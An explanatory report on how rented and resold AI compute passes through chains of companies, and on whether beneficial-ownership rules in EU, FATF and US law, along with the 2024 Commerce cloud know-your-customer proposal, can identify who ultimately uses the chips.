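# Identifying the Real Parties Behind Resold and Sub-Leased AI Compute Through Ownership and Control Rules

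## How AI compute is rented, resold and sub-leased

AI compute is the processing power used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Most of it comes from accelerators, which are chips suited to the calculations these models need, such as Nvidia's H100 and B200. A company can buy accelerators or rent access to someone else's, and rented compute often passes through several companies. One company may own the building, another may own the chips, a third may rent the chips in bulk, and a fourth may use them from another continent. Governments that restrict access to advanced chips want to know who ultimately uses them. They mostly rely on rules that identify who is behind a company by tracing its shareholders or locating its parent company's headquarters. Whether these rules can identify the users of rented compute depends on how it is rented and resold.

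Accelerators and supporting chips make up a server, connected servers make up a cluster, and a data center houses clusters, according to the glossary of *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The most advanced models need tens of thousands of accelerators. Few developers can pay for these up front, so many rent them, as *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains. They usually rent through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider keeps the machines and the customer runs its own software on them over a network. A chatbot subscriber, by contrast, uses a model that someone else has already trained.

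### The layers of a chain

The data center campus that serves OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, has most of the layers, and much about it is public. OpenAI owns neither the buildings nor the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated in November 2026, puts the campus's computing power at the equivalent of about a million H100s and its capital cost at $31.2 billion.

According to the *OpenAI* entry in Baxtel's data center directory, the developer Crusoe built eight buildings on a campus owned by the company Lancium and leases them to Oracle. Bisnow, a property news outlet, reported that Crusoe is building the campus in a joint venture with the asset manager Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure. The technology writer M.G. Siegler adds that JPMorgan provided loans and that Oracle's lease runs for 15 years. None of these parties needs to know what the computers are doing. The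 developer's name is also a poor guide to the user, because Crusoe is putting up two more buildings next door for Microsoft after OpenAI passed on them, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Oracle owns the chips. Elsewhere the chip owner may own the building too, or may rent a corner of one. Neoclouds, the newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out accelerators, do both. Some run their own data centers and others install their chips in colocation facilities, where a landlord supplies space, power and cooling, according to Computer Weekly's *Do neoclouds mean a world where anything is possible?*

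The operator is harder to identify because the word covers two jobs. One is keeping the power, cooling and guards going, and the other is assigning machines to customers, maintaining the network, and granting or cutting off access. The second job brings an operator close to the user. Epoch AI describes Oracle as the chip owner rather than the facility operator at Abilene, while Baxtel says Oracle runs the capacity for OpenAI. These descriptions are compatible because Oracle can do the second job without doing the first.

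The wholesale tenant sits above the operator and rents a large block of capacity for a long period. At Abilene the tenant is OpenAI, which is also the end user, but the two are often different. Computer Weekly names the largest cloud companies, which have many customers of their own, as a major customer base for neoclouds. Ordinary IT distributors also resell this capacity. *As Neocloud GPU Demand Surges, Partners Are Winning AI Deals* (Haranas and Martin, 2026) describes a deal in which the neocloud Nebius supplies dedicated Nvidia GPUs (the most common kind of accelerator) through the distributor TD Synnex, whose partner firms offer them to clients. This is an ordinary sale, with three companies between the chip and its user.

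Resellers buy capacity to sell it on. Stephanie Palazzolo's article *Why Investors in GPU Resellers May End Up Disappointed* describes startups that rent servers from cloud providers, universities and cryptocurrency miners and rent them out again at a slight markup, often with some software added. Other companies end up reselling capacity they rented for their own use. In December 2026, brokers told The Information, for *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, that some AI startups were quietly looking for customers to take rented capacity they didn't need. A startup that passed its provider's identity checks as a user can therefore become a sub-lessor later, when its plans change.

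The next party is the end customer, which logs in and runs its software. Identifying the end customer may not reveal who ends up with the model, because training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, that the customer can hand to anyone. A company might train a model on commission for a client that never opens an account with any provider. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), a commentary on the newest US rule, lists model training by an intermediary for a restricted party among the things a compliance team now has to check for.

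### Contract forms and what the provider can see

Heim and colleagues used interviews and the privacy policies of large and small providers to work out what providers record about their customers. Providers hold names, billing addresses, card details and IP addresses. They also record the type and number of machines each customer uses and for how long, because the bill depends on it. They monitor power draw and the traffic between machines to keep the service running properly, and some log how heavily each accelerator is used. They do not normally look at customers' code or data, and they design their systems so that they cannot.

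Customers can falsify the names, payment cards and IP addresses in these records much more easily than the billed hours, which are very hard to fake. So a provider tends to have a good record of how much computing was done but a poorer one of who did it.

What a provider can see under each type of contract depends on who runs which software, although Heim and colleagues do not break this down by contract type. Under a bare-metal lease, the provider dedicates whole machines to a single customer, which installs its own system on them. The provider can count the machines and measure their electricity use and network traffic from outside, but it sees little of what happens inside them unless the customer agrees to share readings. If the customer then sets up its own cloud business on the leased machines, the provider still sees only one customer.

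A reserved cluster is a block of accelerators rented for a fixed term, with the provider running more of the software. Chris Campbell of the IT firm World Wide Technology gave Haranas and Martin the example of 1,000 Nvidia B300 chips rented for a year at $5 an hour each. That comes to roughly $45 million, of which his firm might keep 5 percent for arranging the deal. Campbell says the provider manages the software up to the level of Kubernetes, which distributes jobs across machines. Such a provider can plausibly see when jobs start, how many machines they occupy and how busy those machines are, but it cannot read the code.

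Hourly cloud rental is the most familiar form. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes the common pricing as a rate per GPU-hour, or even per second, with separate charges for storage and network use. The provider gets a detailed usage log and direct contact with the account holder, but the account may be small and short-lived. A customer that one provider turns away can also spread its work over several others, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies as a general weakness of identity checks.

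In marketplace resale, the owner of the machines deals with the marketplace, and the marketplace deals with the user. The owner's log of chip-hours remains accurate, but it lists the marketplace as the customer. Each further resale adds another company between the owner and the user. The last reseller may well have the user's details, but an investigator would have to work down the chain one company at a time, possibly through several countries.

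Providers could partly get round this by studying the work itself. Heim and colleagues think that providers can probably tell large-scale training from other uses with the data they already have. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cautions that nobody has systematically tested such classifiers on customers who are trying to fool them. Even a perfect classifier would identify only the training run, not who was behind it.

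### Four meanings of "the real party"

People who ask for the real party behind a compute contract can mean at least four things, and the answers need not coincide.

The "real party" behind a compute contract may mean whoever owns the company that signed it or whoever directs that company. The legal owner is whoever appears in the share register. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, and under anti-money-laundering rules the search for that person usually starts at a shareholding of around 25 percent. The person who directs the company appoints its managers and gives them instructions, but may hold no shares. The directors on file may be nominees, who hold their posts on someone else's behalf.

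The money for a lease may come from someone other than the tenant. Siegler thinks OpenAI probably pays its Abilene rent mainly with money from the Japanese investor SoftBank. Chipmakers have started to put money in as well. NDTV Profit's *What Are AI Neoclouds*, drawing on a Goldman Sachs note of July 2026, describes an arrangement in which Nvidia guarantees certain neoclouds a minimum revenue. If a neocloud cannot rent out its capacity, Nvidia makes up the shortfall, and in return it takes a share of revenue above a set level. An investigator who traced the source of funds in such a case could end up at the chipmaker.

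The last meaning is who decides what the chips compute. Under IaaS this is largely the customer, who has significant control over applications, data and security, according to Mondaq's *GPUaaS*, a guide to these contracts. The landlord can cut the power and the provider can close the account, so both can stop the customer's work, but that is much less control than choosing what to train.

Corporate ownership rules apply directly to the first meaning and to some extent to the second. They cover the fourth only where the company that owns the chips, or another company in its group, also uses them. That is not the case at Abilene, where OpenAI's claim on the chips comes from a contract, so a complete list of Oracle's shareholders would not identify OpenAI. Reporters know about that contract, but in other cases the customer's name is not public. NDTV Profit mentions a five-year, $1.32 billion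 deal between the Australian neocloud Sharon AI and an AI lab that neither side has named.

### Why governments ask

The main reason is export controls, which are laws that require a government license before certain goods, software or technology may go to certain countries, users or uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on advanced chips. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names companies, institutions and people to whom exporters may not send controlled US goods without a license. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, the stated aims of the controls on China since 2018 have been to keep China from getting advanced chips and the ability to make them, and to limit its access to the computing and AI applications that depend on those chips.

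Renting out a chip in Malaysia keeps the chip out of China but defeats the aim of keeping its computing power from users there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that, as late as July 2026, US export law did not directly regulate cloud access, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had warned Americans that they might need a license if they knowingly helped train models for certain foreign military or weapons purposes. According to the same paper, BIS could also attach conditions to a chip license. For example, a January 2026 BIS rule in the Federal Register lets certain chips go to China only if, among other things, the recipient checks its own customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. In November 2026, BIS went further with a rule on large-scale remote access, which is meant to stop companies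 from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to BIS's *News and Updates*.

Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are liable for what happens after a distributor resells their chips only if they had "knowledge" of a planned diversion. Sellers must inquire when a transaction shows warning signs, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out.

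Sanctions raise a similar problem, since a provider barred from dealing with a listed person needs to know whether that person is behind the customer. Misuse, such as designing biological weapons, is a third concern. Contract size is a poor warning sign of misuse because, as Avellar and Grunewald note, some of the most worrying uses may not need exceptional amounts of compute.

Oversight of large training runs has the opposite difficulty: the amounts are huge, and a customer can divide them up. Avellar and Grunewald give the usual way of measuring them:

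*Operations = peak operations per second × utilization × seconds × number of accelerators*

A customer running 1,000 accelerators at 40 percent of peak for 30 days performs about 10^24 operations, if each accelerator is capable of 10^15 operations per second (about the level of an H100). A hundred such accounts add up to 10^26, the amount of training at which a US rule of January 2025 put the weights of unpublished models under control, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Spreading one training run over unconnected sites is hard, but spreading it over a hundred accounts in a single data center is easier. Counting operations doesn't show whether those accounts belong to a hundred customers or to one.

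### The data center authorizations of January 2025

The same January 2025 rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, is the best evidence that US regulators had noticed how many companies a data center can involve. BIS already vetted data centers in advance so that they could receive chips without a separate license each time, and the new rule split this program in two. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could apply for universal status, a single authorization to build data centers around the world. Companies from most other countries could apply for national status, which covered specified places up to a specified scale. Neither status allowed building in countries under a US arms embargo. Holders of universal status had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could keep no more than 7 percent in any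 other single country.

The Mondaq summary presents the split as a response to the variety of companies involved, but this is only half convincing because the two categories sort applicants by headquarters, not by role. The roles are clearer in BIS's instructions on who should apply. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* recognized that different parties may own the data center, provide its physical security, own the chips, provide "logical security" (roughly, control of access through software) and use the compute. BIS told the owner of the chips to apply. An owner that could not vouch for everything itself had to name the other entities involved in running the data center, and BIS could demand written assurances from them. A Census Bureau notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), also describes both kinds of status as open to data centers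 that own their computing capacity.

The choice of the chip owner is understandable because it is usually one identifiable company with something to lose. But a customer who rents through two resellers is not obviously involved in running the data center, so the chip owner could have met the duty to name others without naming that customer. BIS never showed how it would handle such a case because it announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, the month in which companies would have had to start complying with most of it. BIS formally withdrew the rule in its remote-access rule of November 19, 2026.

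## The 25 percent test in anti-money-laundering law

BIS could make a chip owner name the companies connected to it, but those names would not reveal the people behind the companies. The most developed rules for finding those people come from laws against money laundering, which means disguising criminal proceeds as legitimate income. These laws require banks and certain other businesses to identify the people who own or control each corporate customer. The rules apply to a compute reseller when it opens a bank account.

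### The three-step search

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, writes the international standard, and countries pass their own laws to match. The standard is a set of Recommendations that FATF (2012) adopted and has revised several times since, including in February 2025. Recommendation 10 covers the checks that banks make on their customers, and Recommendation 24 covers what governments must be able to find out about companies. Both use the same search, which the interpretive note to Recommendation 10 describes in three steps:

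1. The bank looks for people with a controlling ownership interest. A country may define this as a percentage of the shares, and the note to Recommendation 24 caps that percentage at 25.
2. If nobody holds that much, or if the bank doubts that the large shareholder is really in charge, it looks for people who control the company by other means, such as an agreement among shareholders.
3. If it still has nobody, it records the senior managing official, who is usually the chief executive.

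The beneficial owner must be a human being, so when a shareholder is another company, the bank has to keep going up the chain until it reaches people. If it can't identify an owner, it records a manager as a last resort. This is convenient for the bank because the form always has a name on it, but a completed form can look much the same whether or not anyone found the owner.

Cloud providers are not on the EU's list of businesses that must run this search, although US officials proposed a similar duty for them in 2024. A reseller's bank may therefore know more about the reseller's owners than the company that supplies its chips does.

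### The EU regulation

The European Union sets out the search in much more detail in Regulation 2024/1624, nicknamed the "single rulebook" (Transparency International EU, *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership*, 2026). According to its preamble on EUR-Lex, member states had been calculating indirect ownership in different ways, so the same company could have different beneficial owners in different countries. The new rules apply from 10 July 2027, according to Lexgo's legal briefing *European Union* (2026). Until then, national laws based on an older directive remain in force.

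Under the regulation, a person who directly or indirectly holds 25 percent or more of a company's shares, voting rights or other ownership interest is a beneficial owner. The older directive set the threshold at 25 percent plus one share, so four partners with exactly a quarter each fall below it but meet the new one. Rights to profits also count, so an investor entitled to 30 percent of a reseller's profits is a beneficial owner even without voting rights.

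The EU departs further from FATF on control. FATF requires a search for other means of control only if the ownership step fails or leaves doubts. The EU requires both inquiries every time, in parallel, so finding a 30 percent shareholder doesn't end the search. Control means being able to exercise significant influence and impose relevant decisions within the company. Some powers always count, such as a majority of the votes, the right to appoint or remove most of the board, certain veto rights attached to shares, and the power to decide how the company distributes its profits. Other factors, such as family relationships, informal agreements and the use of nominees, may count depending on the case. A person can be a beneficial owner on these grounds without owning any shares.

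This definition is broad, but it would probably not cover people just because they use a company's chips. A tenant that rents every accelerator a company owns decides what all of those chips compute, and the company might fail if the tenant left. But an ordinary lease gives the tenant no say over the company's board, budget or dividends. The people behind the tenant might count as controlling the company if the contract went further, for example by letting the tenant approve the company's investments, because the regulation lists agreements with the company among the possible means of control.

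### Holdings through other companies

Suppose that Ana owns 60 percent of a holding company, which in turn owns 40 percent of a firm that resells compute. The regulation calculates an indirect stake by multiplying the holdings along the chain:

*Ana's stake = 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, or 24 percent*

Ana's 24 percent share is just below the 25 percent threshold. If the reseller and the holding company paid out all their profits, she would receive 24 euros of every 100 the reseller earned, so the multiplication is a fair measure of her financial interest but a poor one of her power. With 60 percent of the holding company, she can choose its board and so decide how it casts its 40 percent of the votes in the reseller. If the reseller's other shareholders are small and scattered, that may be enough to run it.

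Article 54 of the regulation deals with this by testing for control instead of multiplying percentages. A person who controls a company that directly holds 25 percent or more of another company is a beneficial owner of that second company, even if the multiplied percentages come to less than 25. Control through ownership requires 50 percent plus one share. Ana has 60 percent of the holding company, which has 40 percent of the reseller, so she is a beneficial owner of the reseller. She would still be one if the 40 percent were split between two holding companies she controlled, because the article adds together the stakes of companies that the same person controls.

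Under the article, a person can also be a beneficial owner with a multiplied stake below 25 percent. Suppose that Ben owns 30 percent of a holding company that owns 60 percent of the reseller. His multiplied stake is only 18 percent, but he is a beneficial owner because the holding company controls the reseller and he owns more than a quarter of the holding company.

Where nobody controls any company along the way, the percentages in each ownership chain are multiplied, and the results from separate chains are added. Suppose Carla owns 40 percent of a company that holds 40 percent of the reseller, giving her an indirect stake of 16 percent. She also owns exactly 50 percent of another company that holds 20 percent of the reseller, which adds 10 percent. Her total is 26 percent, so she meets the 25 percent test, although neither chain would be enough alone.

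The control rule matters most for long ownership chains. Someone who owns 70 percent of a company, which owns 70 percent of another, and so on for four links, indirectly owns 24.01 percent of the last company (0.7 to the fourth power). A rule based only on multiplication would put this person below the 25 percent threshold at the fourth link, even though they can outvote everyone else at every level. Under the EU rule, they remain a beneficial owner no matter how many majority-owned companies they add to the chain. US sanctions law also traces chains through majority holdings but calculates ownership differently.

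In some structures, the share register alone does not show who has control. If Ana and a partner each owned half of the holding company, each would have an indirect stake of 20 percent and neither would have a majority. But each could block the other, and veto rights can amount to control. Whether they did here might depend on the wording of the holding company's articles of association.

### Five owners at 20 percent

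Suppose five people each own 20 percent of the reseller directly. None reaches 25 percent and there is no intermediate company to examine, so only control by other means could make any of them a beneficial owner. If three of them have agreed to vote together, they share 60 percent of the votes. The regulation treats them as holding a majority because they act in concert, so all three would be beneficial owners. But a voting agreement can be private, and the company or its bank has to find out about it.

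If there is no such agreement, the company has no beneficial owner in the legal sense. It must then file a statement saying so, explain why, and give the details of all its senior managing officials, meaning the executive members of its management body and the people who run it from day to day. The filing does not list the five shareholders as beneficial owners, so an investigator who wants to know who is behind the reseller gets the names of managers, who may be recently hired employees.

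The EU has at least made this outcome easier to recognize. The older directive counted managers named in this way as beneficial owners, which made it hard to tell a real owner from a stand-in. The preamble to the new regulation states that they are not beneficial owners, and that difficulty in obtaining information does not justify naming them. Companies must also keep records of what they did to find the real owners. A bank can also ask the company for its legal owners, so it may still be able to learn the five names.

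Owners are harder to identify if five companies registered abroad each hold 20 percent. If one person secretly owned all five, the rule for adding up holdings would correctly attribute 100 percent to that person. But the bank can add the holdings only if it knows who owns each company, and a reseller that wants to hide its owner can present the five as unrelated investors.

State-owned companies pose a similar problem. No individual owns a state, so tracing the shares of a company owned by a foreign government will probably identify only a manager, unless an official personally controls the company. This may not matter much to a bank worried about stolen money, but an export-control agency might care far more about the state's shareholding than about the manager.

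### How well registers work

EU countries keep central registers of beneficial owners. A company must report a new owner within 28 days and check its information at least once a year. The information on each owner includes a date of birth, an address, nationalities, an identity document number, and the nature and size of the interest. If the ownership structure includes several companies, the filing must also describe how they are connected. The regulation is designed so that officials can compare the register with the company's own records and with those of banks and other regulated businesses. This catches careless mistakes and companies that tell different stories to different people. It is much weaker against a company that tells everyone the same false story, because all three sources may rest on what the company said.

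The United Kingdom opened a free public ownership register in 2016, but its registrar had little power to check what companies filed. The campaign group Global Witness analyzed the data in *The Companies We Keep* (2018) and found more than 4,000 listed owners under the age of two. The UK has since given the registrar powers to question and reject filings, and compulsory identity checks began in November 2025. The checks should keep infants from being listed as owners. They confirm that a listed owner exists, but they can't show whether that person is acting for someone else.

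A nominee is the obvious way around an identity check, since the nominee is a real person with real documents. The regulation requires nominee shareholders and directors to tell the company whom they act for and who that party's beneficial owners are. The company must pass this on to the register. Member states must set penalties for breaches, which can include fines for nominees who don't disclose. However, the duty to disclose falls on people whose job may be to conceal the owner. Honest nominees, such as a law firm holding shares during a sale, will comply. Identifying the owner behind a dishonest nominee usually takes a leak, a bank record or an investigation, because the contract between them is private.

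Public access would let more people look for such problems, but the EU has narrowed it. A 2018 directive had opened the registers to any member of the public. The EU Court of Justice struck that provision down on 22 November 2022, in *WM and Sovim v Luxembourg Business Registers*, as a disproportionate interference with privacy and data protection. Luxembourg and the Netherlands, among others, soon closed their registers to the public. Directive 2024/1640 has since created a right of access for people with a "legitimate interest", including journalists, civil society groups and academics who work on money laundering. Member states had until July 2026 to put that into national law. Authorities can still search the registers, and so can banks when they check customers.

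The privacy objection is serious, since a public entry can expose an owner to fraud or worse. But outsiders found the errors in the British register by downloading all of it and looking for absurd entries, which is harder when each user has to justify access. The directive allows access for businesses that want to check a prospective partner for links to money laundering, but it is not clear that a compute provider worried about export controls would qualify.

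The regulation also leaves a gap for foreign companies. A company formed outside the EU has to register its owners only in certain cases, such as when it buys real estate in the EU, wins a public contract or becomes the customer of certain higher-risk regulated businesses. A Singaporean firm would have to register if it bought a data center in Frankfurt, but not if it only rented all the chips inside, unless something else it did triggered the duty.

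### The US register

The United States began building a national register of company owners but has since dismantled most of it. The Corporate Transparency Act of January 2021 required companies to report their owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). They had to name anyone who owned at least 25 percent of the company or had substantial control over it, including senior officers. A company with five equal owners, each below the threshold, would therefore still have reported its senior officers.

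Reporting began in January 2024 and soon faced lawsuits. In March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing the Act against US companies, and FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) exempted them from reporting. That interim rule left about 20,000 of roughly 32 million companies covered, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. A final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Foreign companies that register to do business in a US state still have to report their foreign owners, but not their American ones.

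The exemption depends on where a company was formed, not on who owns it. Bisanz and colleagues note that no domestic entity has to file, whatever its size, structure or ownership. A Singaporean reseller that registers to do business in Texas must report its foreign owners. If the same owners rent the same chips through a Delaware company, that company reports nothing. FinCEN justified keeping the duty for foreign companies by citing their higher national security risks, but owners who want to stay hidden can avoid it by forming a company in the United States.

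FinCEN justified the exemption mainly on cost. It had estimated that initial reports would take $21.7 billion worth of labor in the first year, or roughly $680 per company, and $3.3 billion a year after that. Updates would have cost another $1 billion in the first year and $2.3 billion in later ones. Most of the companies were small and law-abiding. FinCEN acknowledged that the exemption could create illicit-finance risks and that it had been unable to quantify the value of the lost information. The high cost made the exemption easier to defend, but it doesn't show that the register was useless.

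GAO's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, cites FinCEN's estimate that the final rule would save only about $233,000 more in the first year, because the interim rule had already removed nearly all of the burden. The final rule made the change permanent, and U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) also announced that FinCEN would delete the information it held about US persons. CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law* puts the number of reports that US companies had filed at about 15 million.

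Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued over both the exemption and the deletion on October 27, 2026. They argue that Congress never authorized FinCEN to exempt more than 99.9 percent of the companies covered, as National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* reports. FinCEN plans to finish the deletion by February 2027. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, it is unclear whether the deletion has begun, and the exemptions remain in force while the case proceeds. If the states win, domestic companies could have to report again.

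County prosecutors in Minnesota and Arizona have filed a separate suit. Their best argument, as CBS News describes it, is that the government has to collect ownership information in advance because investigators can't know which companies they will need to look into. Without the register, they say, they must subpoena one bank after another to find out who is behind a shell company, and the answers are often incomplete or wrong. The Treasury replies that collecting owners' names indiscriminately does not give law enforcement very valuable information.

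Banks must still ask corporate customers to name their beneficial owners when they open an account. FinCEN relied on this when it created the exemption, but the law also requires it to revise the banks' rule now that the register has shrunk. New York has required foreign limited liability companies doing business there to disclose their owners since January 2026, according to the law firm Troutman. A bank's files are therefore the most likely place to find the name of a US-formed compute reseller's owner, but a chip supplier has no right to see them.

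FinCEN's interim rule quotes a February 2025 presidential memorandum that told the Treasury to consider a "Know Your Customer's Customer" standard for banks in transactions related to Iran. Ownership thresholds all apply to a customer's shareholders and their shareholders. A compute reseller's users are its paying customers, so a check on the customer's customers would at least target them.

### The case for a lower threshold

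If five equal owners can avoid a 25 percent threshold, a natural response is to lower it. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) lowered its ownership reporting threshold from 10 percent to 5 percent on October 29, 2026, for companies that need its authorization under section 214 of the Communications Act to provide international telecommunications services. *Unpacking The FCC's International Section 214 Overhaul* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, explains that these companies must now report anyone who directly or indirectly holds at least 5 percent of the equity or votes, as well as anyone with a controlling interest. The FCC can use this information to decide whether to refer a company to the executive branch for a national security review.

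The arithmetic gives some support to lower thresholds. With a 25 percent threshold, five equal owners can all stay below it. Staying below 15 percent takes seven equal owners, 10 percent takes eleven, and 5 percent takes twenty-one. Recruiting twenty-one trustworthy accomplices is much harder than recruiting five. Lower thresholds also help when small holdings add up, because investigators can see the same surname, address or lender recurring among minor shareholders.

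The cost rises for the same reason. At most four people can directly hold 25 percent or more of a company's shares, but twenty can hold 5 percent, and each of those holdings may be owned through another chain of companies. Most of the extra holders will be passive investors. Listed companies may not even know who holds 6 percent, because their shares trade all day. The FCC therefore does not require a US public company to report holders of between 5 and 10 percent unless it has actual knowledge of them, which includes what it should know from its share register and securities filings.

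The FCC called the lower threshold "critical" to its review and referred to an "evolving threat environment", but this judgment about risk does not by itself show that holders of 5 to 10 percent have caused harm. The better argument for the rule is that it covers a limited group of companies that already need a license and run sensitive networks. Large compute resellers resemble these companies more than they resemble the 32 million businesses that the Corporate Transparency Act covered. Even if a stricter filing cost ten times FinCEN's average, a thousand resellers would together spend only about $7 million in the first year.

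The EU could in principle do something similar. Member states can notify the European Commission of types of company with a higher risk of money laundering or terrorist financing, and the Commission has until July 2029 to assess whether they need a lower threshold. That threshold would normally be no higher than 15 percent, though the Commission may set it between 15 and 25 percent if it considers that more proportionate. However, the Commission has to act on the basis of those risks, and evading chip controls is a different risk, so someone would have to show that compute resellers are also attractive to launderers.

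With a lower threshold, owners could still hide behind nominees, and the rule would still reveal nothing about the reseller's customers. According to *Unpacking The FCC’s International Section 214 Overhaul*, the FCC's order requires carriers to report not only shareholders but also outside service providers that can access their networks, systems or records from a foreign adversary country, whoever owns those providers. Compute resellers could similarly be asked who can log in to their machines, and from where.

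## The 2024 US proposal for cloud providers and foreign resellers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies that provide infrastructure as a service to identify their foreign customers and the people who own or control those customers, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The Department does not appear to have finalized the rule. The proposal is still useful to examine because it applied the 25 percent test directly to rented compute and tried to address resale.

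### Two executive orders

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended, to counter foreign hackers' use of US servers. The hackers were renting servers for short periods and moving on before investigators could get the records, and some rented through foreign resellers that might not know who their customers were. The order required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which US cloud providers would verify the identity of foreign account holders, including any "lessee or sub-lessee". It also let the department restrict accounts held by particular foreigners, or by anyone in a particular country.

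President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 also called for providers to report foreigners who used their machines to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and to ensure that foreign resellers verified their own customers. Commerce proposed one rule to implement both orders, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), and took comments until April 29, 2024.

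Trump revoked the Biden order on his first day back in office (White House, 2025). The 2021 order seems to have survived, since a presidential notice in the Federal Register (2026) still lists it among the measures taken under a continuing cyber emergency. The revocation therefore removed the instruction to require training reports and reseller checks, but left the instruction to verify foreign customers. Commerce might be able to justify reseller checks under the 2021 order alone, because it mentions sub-lessees.

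There is little evidence about the proposal's current status. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an automated third-party page that tracks the document, showed no matching final rule in early 2026, but it could have missed one. It is also unclear whether Commerce has formally withdrawn the proposal.

### The academic case for checking customers

The main academic argument for these checks appeared in the same month as Biden's order. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, started from the cloud gap in the export controls. They opposed a blanket ban on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, which they thought would reduce US providers' market share and push China toward its own alternatives. They preferred to identify customers and cut off the dangerous ones. A provider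 can meter rented compute and switch it off, whereas a seller can't take back an exported chip. Microsoft had already called for bank-style checks on compute customers, and Egan and Heim worked out how they might operate.

Egan and Heim's full checks would apply only above a threshold, set at first around the amount of compute used to train models such as GPT-4. Providers could use billing records to watch customers who reached 50 and then 80 percent of the threshold, and complete the checks before anyone crossed it. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use far less compute than the threshold and a handful use far more.

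A provider would ask each customer to name its directors and beneficial owners and state its purpose, and would look into sub-leasing "where relevant". An unclear source of funding or large data flows to a country of concern could mark a customer as high-risk. Besides ownership, these checks cover who pays for the compute and, to some extent, who uses it.

Egan and Heim also discussed how customers might evade the scheme. AI developers could split up their projects, just as people began splitting up their deposits when US banks had to report transactions above $10,000. Providers could catch some of this by comparing customer lists, although antitrust law may limit what competitors can share. Egan and Heim hoped that the federal ownership register due to open in January 2024 would be of some help against shell companies. That register no longer covers companies formed in the United States,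 so a provider following their plan would now depend much more on what the customer chose to disclose, or on the government spot checks they also suggested.

### What providers had to find out

Commerce proposed requiring US providers to check the identity of every foreign customer, including people on free trials, regardless of how much compute they used. The checks would apply whether a customer used a whole dedicated machine or shared one. Each provider would have to write a customer identification program, a procedure for establishing who its customers are, and certify it to Commerce every year.

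The program had to collect at least the following from a foreign customer:

- its name, its address and the places from which it would use the service
- for a company, the country whose law it was formed under and the names of its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the IP addresses used to reach or manage the account, with the date and time of each access

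Under the proposal, providers could choose how to verify a customer's identity, with or without documents, as long as they formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer really was. They would have to keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used. Commerce left out national identification numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome. The payment details and access logs are probably the most useful for investigating a resale chain, since they record activity that a share register doesn't.

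US customers were exempt once a provider had established that they were American. Until then, according to National Law Review, the provider would apparently have to assume they were foreign. A company formed in Delaware was a US person, but it was exempt only if all its beneficial owners were US persons too, so a foreigner couldn't avoid the checks simply by forming a US company.

The proposal defined a beneficial owner as any individual who owned or controlled at least 25 percent of the customer or exercised "substantial control" over it. Unlike the three-step search in anti-money-laundering rules, this definition applied both tests from the start. Commerce did not define substantial control and asked the public what it should mean. If the term had included senior officers, as it did in FinCEN's rule, the person on file might have been a hired manager.

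The ownership test was also less precise than the EU's. FinCEN's definition, which Egan and Heim quote, covers people who own a company "directly or indirectly", but Commerce left those words out of its proposal. Ana, who owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 40 percent of the reseller, would probably still have counted because she controls the holding company's stake. Ben, who owns 30 percent of a holding company that owns 60 percent of the reseller, probably would not have counted, although the EU's rule covers him.

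Five foreigners could have avoided the checks by forming a Delaware company, taking 20 percent each, and hiring an American to run it. None of them would have met the 25 percent test, and if none had substantial control, the American manager would have been the only beneficial owner. The provider could then have treated the company as fully American and stopped checking.

Under the proposal's definition, only people who own or control the *customer* are beneficial owners, and the customer is whoever signed the contract. A reseller's tenant is therefore neither the customer nor a beneficial owner, although the proposal sometimes refers to the beneficial owners of an *account*, which might seem to include whoever uses the machines.

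### How far the duty followed resold capacity

Commerce proposed to regulate foreign resellers through their US suppliers. A US provider could sell to a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran a similar identification program. The provider would have to give Commerce a list of its foreign resellers every year and hand over a reseller's written program within ten days of a request. If the provider knew that a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have 30 days to end the relationship.

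The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. For a one-year cluster rental worth $45 million, the maximum would have been $90 million.

The reseller, however, would have kept its own customer files. Commerce would have learned how a reseller in Singapore checked its customers and how many it had failed to verify, but usually not the customers' names. US investigators might still have had to ask a foreign company for those, which was one of the difficulties that led to the proposal.

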